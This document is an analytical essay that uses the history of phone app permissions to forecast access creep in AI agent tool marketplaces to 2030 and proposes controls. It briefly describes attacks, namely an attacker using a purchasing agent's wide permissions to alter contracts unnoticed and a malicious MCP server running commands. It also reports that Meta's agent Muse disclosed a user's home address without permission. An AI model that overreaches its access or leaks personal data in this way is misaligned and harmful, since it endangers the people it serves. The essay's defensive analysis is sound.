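Combining access across apps was a smaller problem on phones than it is with agents. An app that could read contacts and use the internet listed both permissions in one manifest. Two apps could pool their access only if someone had written code for it. Reardon and colleagues found a few cases of this. Facebook developers could combine data more easily because each user had the same identifier in every app, and one company offered 163 apps. An agent can combine tools without special code or a shared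 owner because the model can pass data from one tool to another.

The last row of the table matters most for forecasting. Doubling the number of tools quadruples the number of paths, so users' exposure could grow even if average access per tool stays flat or falls.

### Unused tools take up space

Agents will probably have fewer tools loaded at a time, because loaded tools take up room in the model's prompt, a limit that didn't apply to unneeded permissions on phones. Agents' access will fall only if hosts also disconnect tools or narrow the tools' access tokens.

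### Phones that run agents

Google is now building agents into Android, which puts phone permissions and agents in the same system. In February 2026 it announced AppFunctions, then in early beta, which let an app offer actions that an agent can carry out, such as creating a note in a notes app. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* calls them the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. They work on Android 16 and later, and an agent or app must hold a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to find and use them.

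This restores a named permission at the operating-system level, which MCP lacks. But the permission covers calling functions, whereas Android's older permissions each name a kind of data. An agent without access to contacts might still get a friend's phone number through another app's function. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the outcome depends on which functions each developer offers.

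Google's assistant Gemini can also operate apps directly. It opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it for the user, and stops before checkout so the user can confirm. Gemini can do this only in apps on a list that Google controls, according to *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026). The app must also carry the same signing certificate as its Google Play version, which stops an impostor from using a listed app's name.

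The feature started with six apps in March 2026, and Google said in July that it would cover more than 40. By November the list had 114 apps on the stable version of Android and 20 more in a test version. Some of these, including Microsoft Word, didn't yet work with it.

An approved list is stricter than anything Google applied to ordinary permissions, and it works across competing app stores because Android enforces it wherever the user got the app. But it limits which apps Gemini can operate and does little to limit what Gemini may do inside them. It also gives Google power over competition. In India, Gemini can operate the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Apple's tracking prompt led to years of complaints about a platform owner setting the terms for other companies, and this list could lead to similar complaints.

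In October, Google also previewed a Connected Apps Platform, which lets developers connect their services to Gemini and Google Search (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*). If developers adopt it widely, Google will control the agent, the operating system and a large source of tools. The history of phone permissions would then be a much better guide to agents on Android than to agents on a computer, where no company controls all three.

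## Forecasts for agent tool marketplaces to 2030

The history of mobile app permissions supports seven forecasts about agent tools. Each has a date and a test that an outsider could run using public information. The author set the probabilities by judgement rather than with a model, starting from what happened on phones and adjusting where agents differ.

| Forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
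| 1. Unneeded access stays common in stores that attach no consequence to it | End of 2028 | 80% |
| 2. More updates add access than remove it | End of 2028 | 85% |
| 3. Many servers keep older, broader ways of granting access until somebody sets a deadline | End of 2028 | 80% |
| 4. Most major agents stop asking before each action by default | End of 2027 | 80% |
| 5. After a public incident, a large store restricts one sensitive kind of access, and requests for it fall by at least 70% | End of 2029 | 60% |
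| 6. Part of that access moves to places the store's rule doesn't cover | End of 2030 | 80%, if forecast 5 comes true |
| 7. A competition authority opens a formal case over rules that favour a host's own agent | End of 2030 | 65% |

A large store here means a marketplace with at least 10,000 listings, or the main directory of an agent with at least ten million users.

### Unneeded access without a penalty

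Phone app developers rarely gave up access unless keeping it had consequences for them. In 2010, when Google imposed no penalty for asking, Stowaway flagged about a third of Android apps as requesting permissions they didn't need. The share of Chrome extensions with unused permissions did not change over six months.

For skills, the baseline is SkillScope's rate of 9.6%. The forecast is that the same test will still flag at least 7% of skills at the end of 2028 in an open marketplace that doesn't block, demote or remove skills for unneeded access. Wu and colleagues have published SkillScope's code, so anyone who can pay for the model calls can run it. A newer model may judge the same skills differently, so whoever repeats the test should first run it on a fixed set of hand-labelled skills to see whether its judgments have changed.

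*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that the changes skill authors made for security reasons rarely led to an observable drop in risk.

The forecast could fail if removing unneeded access becomes almost effortless. A coding agent can check in minutes whether a tool needs each kind of access, and AgentBound already writes manifests automatically. Developers could then remove access they requested carelessly, even without a penalty for keeping it, while keeping access that earns them money. The probability is 80% rather than higher mainly because nobody has measured how much of the excess access in skills is careless.

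### Updates that add more than they remove

At the Google Play rates that Taylor and Martinovic measured (13.2% for additions and 7.9% for removals), 1,000 updated tools would yield 132 additions and 79 removals a quarter. The table shows the results at other rates.

| Rates used | Tools adding access | Tools removing access | Difference per 1,000 updated tools | Difference per 1,000 listed tools, if 14% get an update |
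|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play average | 132 | 79 | +53 | +7 |
| Quarter with the largest gap (to September 2015) | 162 | 56 | +106 | +15 |
| Quarter with the smallest gap (to June 2016) | 117 | 98 | +19 | +3 |
| Average removals, half the additions | 66 | 79 | −13 | −2 |

Additions outnumbered removals in every quarter that Taylor and Martinovic measured, though the gap varied more than fivefold. If additions stayed at their average rate, removals would have to rise by two thirds to match them (13.2 ÷ 7.9 = 1.67).

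The last column uses the share of Google Play apps updated in a typical quarter, and the result depends heavily on that share. Suppose a store has 1,000 tools throughout the 16 quarters from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. If every tool were updated every quarter, additions would outnumber removals by 848 (16 × 53). If 14% were updated each quarter, the difference would be about 119. Each addition is a tool that gained access in a given quarter, so the same tool can be counted several times.

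Some skills may change even less often than phone apps. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software-engineering skills it studied on ClawHub had stopped at their first release, including 969 with only one version. ClawHub was the only marketplace in the study that published version histories, which limits where this forecast can be tested on skills. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) instead rebuilt the histories of 3,159 skills from code repositories and found that 60% of the revised skills ended up longer, but a longer skill doesn't necessarily access more data.

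MCP servers change faster. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that between their servers' first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server still rose.

*SchemaCaps* (2026), a pilot study, comes closest to counting how much access tools have. It compared successive releases of the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers. The newer releases added 907 tools. Among tools present in both releases, the study's figures imply 84 changes that widened what a tool could reach while keeping every old call valid, so a host that checked only whether old calls still worked would have missed them all.

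Two packages account for 62 of those changes, and one of them added local file path options to 37 tools, so a few developers can change the total a lot. In addition, a quarter of the options the method flagged were false positives, and it missed at least 40% of those it should have flagged.

Repeating this comparison on several hundred servers, and counting removals as carefully as additions, could settle the forecast. The forecast is correct if more releases widen access than narrow it over 2027 and 2028. It is most likely to fail if developers trim their tool lists to save prompt space.

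### Older grants that last until a deadline

Android developers whose apps requested too many permissions delayed adopting runtime prompts, some for about three years, until Google's store deadlines forced them to switch or stop updating their apps. According to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), MCP's rules allow servers to support old and new protocol versions side by side and set no deadline for dropping the old ones.

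Fixed tokens and keys, the older route to access, often carry all of their owner's rights and work until somebody replaces them. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, about half of the remote MCP servers that required a credential relied on one. The forecast is that at least a quarter will still do so at the end of 2028. If a large host or the protocol's maintainers set a deadline for ending their use before then, the test becomes whether the share falls by half within a year of the deadline. Other researchers can check either outcome by repeating the scan.

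Internet standards have sometimes spread quickly without a deadline. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* cites studies of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, and QUIC, a newer way of carrying it. A few large operators drove much of the early uptake of TLS 1.3. Large operators adopted QUIC almost all at once, while people who ran their own servers took years. If a handful of hosting companies come to run most MCP servers, they could retire fixed keys in a single update.

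In MCPEvol-Bench, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Old login methods may disappear with the servers that use them, unless developers copy them into new servers.

### Fewer questions before each action

Google replaced a single approval at installation with separate permission requests on Android. That history is weak evidence against this forecast, because agents ask for permission far more often than phones do, and Claude Code users already approve nearly every request.

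By the end of 2027, at least four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested will, on default settings, finish a routine task that writes or sends something without asking the user before each step. The forecast excludes payments and permanent deletions. Up to three of the agents may already do this, if Anthropic completed the change it announced for October. Anyone can check by opening new accounts, asking each agent to email a weather forecast to a colleague, and noting every question it asks.

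A bad enough incident could reverse the trend. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Vogel (2026) argues in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* for setting permission rules before agents act. But rules that a user sets in advance are a form of standing approval, so proposals like this could speed up the change. Only a legal requirement for human agreement to whole classes of action would clearly stop it.

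### A restriction after an incident

Facebook tightened its review of apps after the Cambridge Analytica case, and Google reported a 98% fall in the number of apps with access after its ban on reading texts and call logs. The forecast for agent tools has three parts, and all of them have to happen by the end of 2029:

- An incident that reporters trace to a marketplace tool becomes widely known (95%).
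- A large store responds by barring most tools from one kind of access, and not just by removing the tool at fault (70%).
- Listings that ask for that access fall by at least 70% (90%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%.

The first part is nearly certain because serious flaws have already appeared. Errico and colleagues describe one in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it.

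The second part is weaker, because removing one bad tool harms a store much less than turning away hundreds of honest developers. Skills also come without a list of the access they need, so a store can't filter them by it. A rule would be easier to apply to remote servers, whose tokens have scopes.

Access to a whole mailbox is the permission that marketplaces are most likely to restrict. Login codes and password resets arrive by email, much as they did in the text messages that Google stopped most Android apps from reading, and a tool that needs one message rarely needs the rest.

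Researchers would need copies of the store's listings from before and after the rule, including the scopes each remote server requests. A percentage from the store without that data would not settle the question.

### Where the access would go

On phones, some developers responded to new rules by keeping an old target version or by collecting email addresses instead of the advertising identifier. If a large store restricts a kind of access, some developers will probably offer it through unlisted servers or ask users to paste in a key. Hosts may also build features that use that access into their own tools.

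Some companies already do without a server. Cloudflare, Expo, Stripe and Sentry each ship a command-line program and a skill that teaches any agent to use it (*@skills*, 2026). The paper attributes this to the work of building a server and the prompt space that tool descriptions take up, and nothing in it suggests that the four are avoiding a rule. But because such a program runs on the user's computer with the user's own login, no MCP store can block it.

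Agents have also begun to write skills. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP. One of the eleven, Hermes, creates and revises skills based on tasks it has finished. Google's Gemini CLI uses past sessions to draft changes to skills for the user to review. A skill that an agent writes for its own use never passes through a store. If most skills are made this way by 2030, the forecasts about stores could matter much less, even if they all come true.

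Displacement is hard to measure from inside a store. Researchers could count public code repositories outside the store that request the restricted access, and compare them with repositories that request a similar kind of access that the rule did not restrict. The forecast comes true if the first group grows at least 20% more than the second in the year after the rule. Pasted keys leave no public trace, so this test would miss some of the displacement.

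It would fail if the host enforced the rule on every tool, wherever the user got it, as Android does with the list of apps that Gemini may operate.

### Hosts' own agents and competition law

Hosts' own agents will probably end up with the widest access, because a host can let its own agent skip the listing, review and consent that it requires of outside tools. Apple's tracking rule similarly spared Apple's own advertising, and four European authorities took action over it. A host's developer documentation should show whether outside tools can get the same access.

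Competition cases are slow, and the German one over Apple's prompt took more than five years. The forecast therefore requires only that an authority open a formal case by the end of 2030. The case would appear in the authority's public register. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a final decision by that date.

A competition case usually requires a dominant company, and nobody controls agents on computers the way Apple controls the iPhone. If hosts keep competing closely, a developer shut out by one can go to another, and authorities may see no grounds for a case. Google is more exposed because it controls Android.

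*AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) doesn't favour sweeping new rules for now because they may be "heavy-handed". A case under existing law would not need new rules, so the CMA's position lowers the probability only a little.

### Official guidance and proposals in 2026

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company whose agents already handle customer records would have to withdraw them to follow this advice.

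Other parts of the agencies' advice are easier to follow. They recommend a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools that fixes the version of each. They warn against checking an agent's permissions only at startup, since an attacker can exploit the old decision later. For approvals, they recommend both human control points and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, so their advice leaves room for automatic review.

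In one example of how access accumulates, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker then breaks into a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

Data protection authorities have started with users and large providers. Spain's authority, the AEPD, tells people to give agents limited access rather than unlimited authority, according to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026). When Meta launched Muse in the UK, it agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting to the Information Commission, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).

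The ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explained how existing law applies to personal agents, and in November the four regulators wrote to ministers with their expectations of firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and that it expects firms to work out which of these activities need authorisation. In its guidance, the CMA expects businesses to have people review their agents' performance regularly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

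*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes giving each skill an Android-style manifest with permission groups and protection levels. It translates every tool call into a standard named capability, so one policy can work on different agents. This would give skills the permission list they lack, if hosts agreed to enforce it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels. For an agent that emails a forecast, a host would decide whether the agent can see the mail tool, whether the current step needs it, and which recipient it may email. The host would also limit how much of the mailbox the model receives and which permissions a helper agent inherits. The review recommends that tests of such systems count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

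### Steps to take now

These steps run from the strongest phone evidence to the weakest.

A store operator could restrict one sensitive kind of access, starting with tools that read a whole mailbox, and offer a narrower route, such as a tool that hands over only the messages a user picks. The phone evidence is strongest for this option because Google's ban very probably cut apps' access to texts more than prompts or warnings would have. Some users would lose features, and the store would need a review team that can handle appeals, which small phone app developers found hard to get. Developers would evade the rule by overstating what their tool does or by moving outside the store, so the host should apply the same limit to unlisted tools.

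A host could enforce limits outside the model by running every local server and script in a sandbox that opens only the folders and web addresses the task needs. It could also ask the user before any tool sends data out of a session that has already read private data. Of the measures tried on phones, only technical limits have evidence of reducing harm, though that evidence comes from two imperfect cases. AgentBound added less than a millisecond per call in tests, so delay is a smaller problem than tools that stop working until someone adjusts their limits.

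Users will switch off a sandbox that breaks their work, and an attacker can still send data out of a sandbox through an approved address. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests a less restrictive approach, in which the agent sees how much access each tool has when choosing between them. The model still chooses the tool, so a host should use this approach alongside a sandbox.

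A store or large host could set a date for retiring old grants by announcing that it will drop servers that accept only fixed keys after, say, twelve months. Google's deadlines probably sped up the move to runtime prompts on phones, although the evidence has no comparison group. Phone developers could avoid those deadlines by not updating their apps, so the date should cover existing listings as well as new versions. Some abandoned but useful servers would stop working.

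A marketplace could compare each tool with similar ones and warn the developer if it requests unusual access. Google's warnings to phone app developers had only a modest effect, but a warning takes little work to send once the comparison exists. Peddinti and colleagues noted that a developer could distort the comparison by publishing many similar apps that all request the same permission, but thought few would bother because only the developer sees the warning. An agent can now write a hundred near-identical skills in an afternoon, and a store that used the comparison to rank tools would give developers a reason to distort it.

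A company could approve tools before employees can use them and keep the checked tools, with fixed versions, in a private registry. It could also route all calls through one gateway and issue each agent a token for its task. Errico and colleagues, whose employers sell such controls, recommend most of these measures. The evidence from phones is indirect and consists of lower malware rates in screened app stores.

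Some companies will have little choice but to restrict their agents' access to tools. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an identity-checking system at a financial firm whose tools began with broad permissions because the firm's access software couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. Nobody had abused the permissions, but the unneeded access was itself an audit problem. Restricting access takes staff time and slows the adoption of new tools. Employees in a hurry will paste personal keys into an agent or copy a skill folder onto their own machine, so the company also has to block tools that don't come through the registry.

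**Regulators could require stores to publish counts.** There is little evidence that regulators reduced excessive access on phones, and the decisions on Apple's prompt concerned its fairness to competitors. A regulator could still fill the gap in reporting that made Google's figures so hard to judge. Large stores would report every quarter how many listed tools can reach each kind of sensitive data, how many requests the store refused, and how many people installed the tools that passed.

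Stores already hold much of this information, so the reports would cost little compared with most regulation. A store could improve its numbers by redefining "sensitive", as Google could with "excessive access", so the regulator would have to set the definitions. The ICO could begin with the reports that Meta has agreed to make on Muse, if it publishes them.
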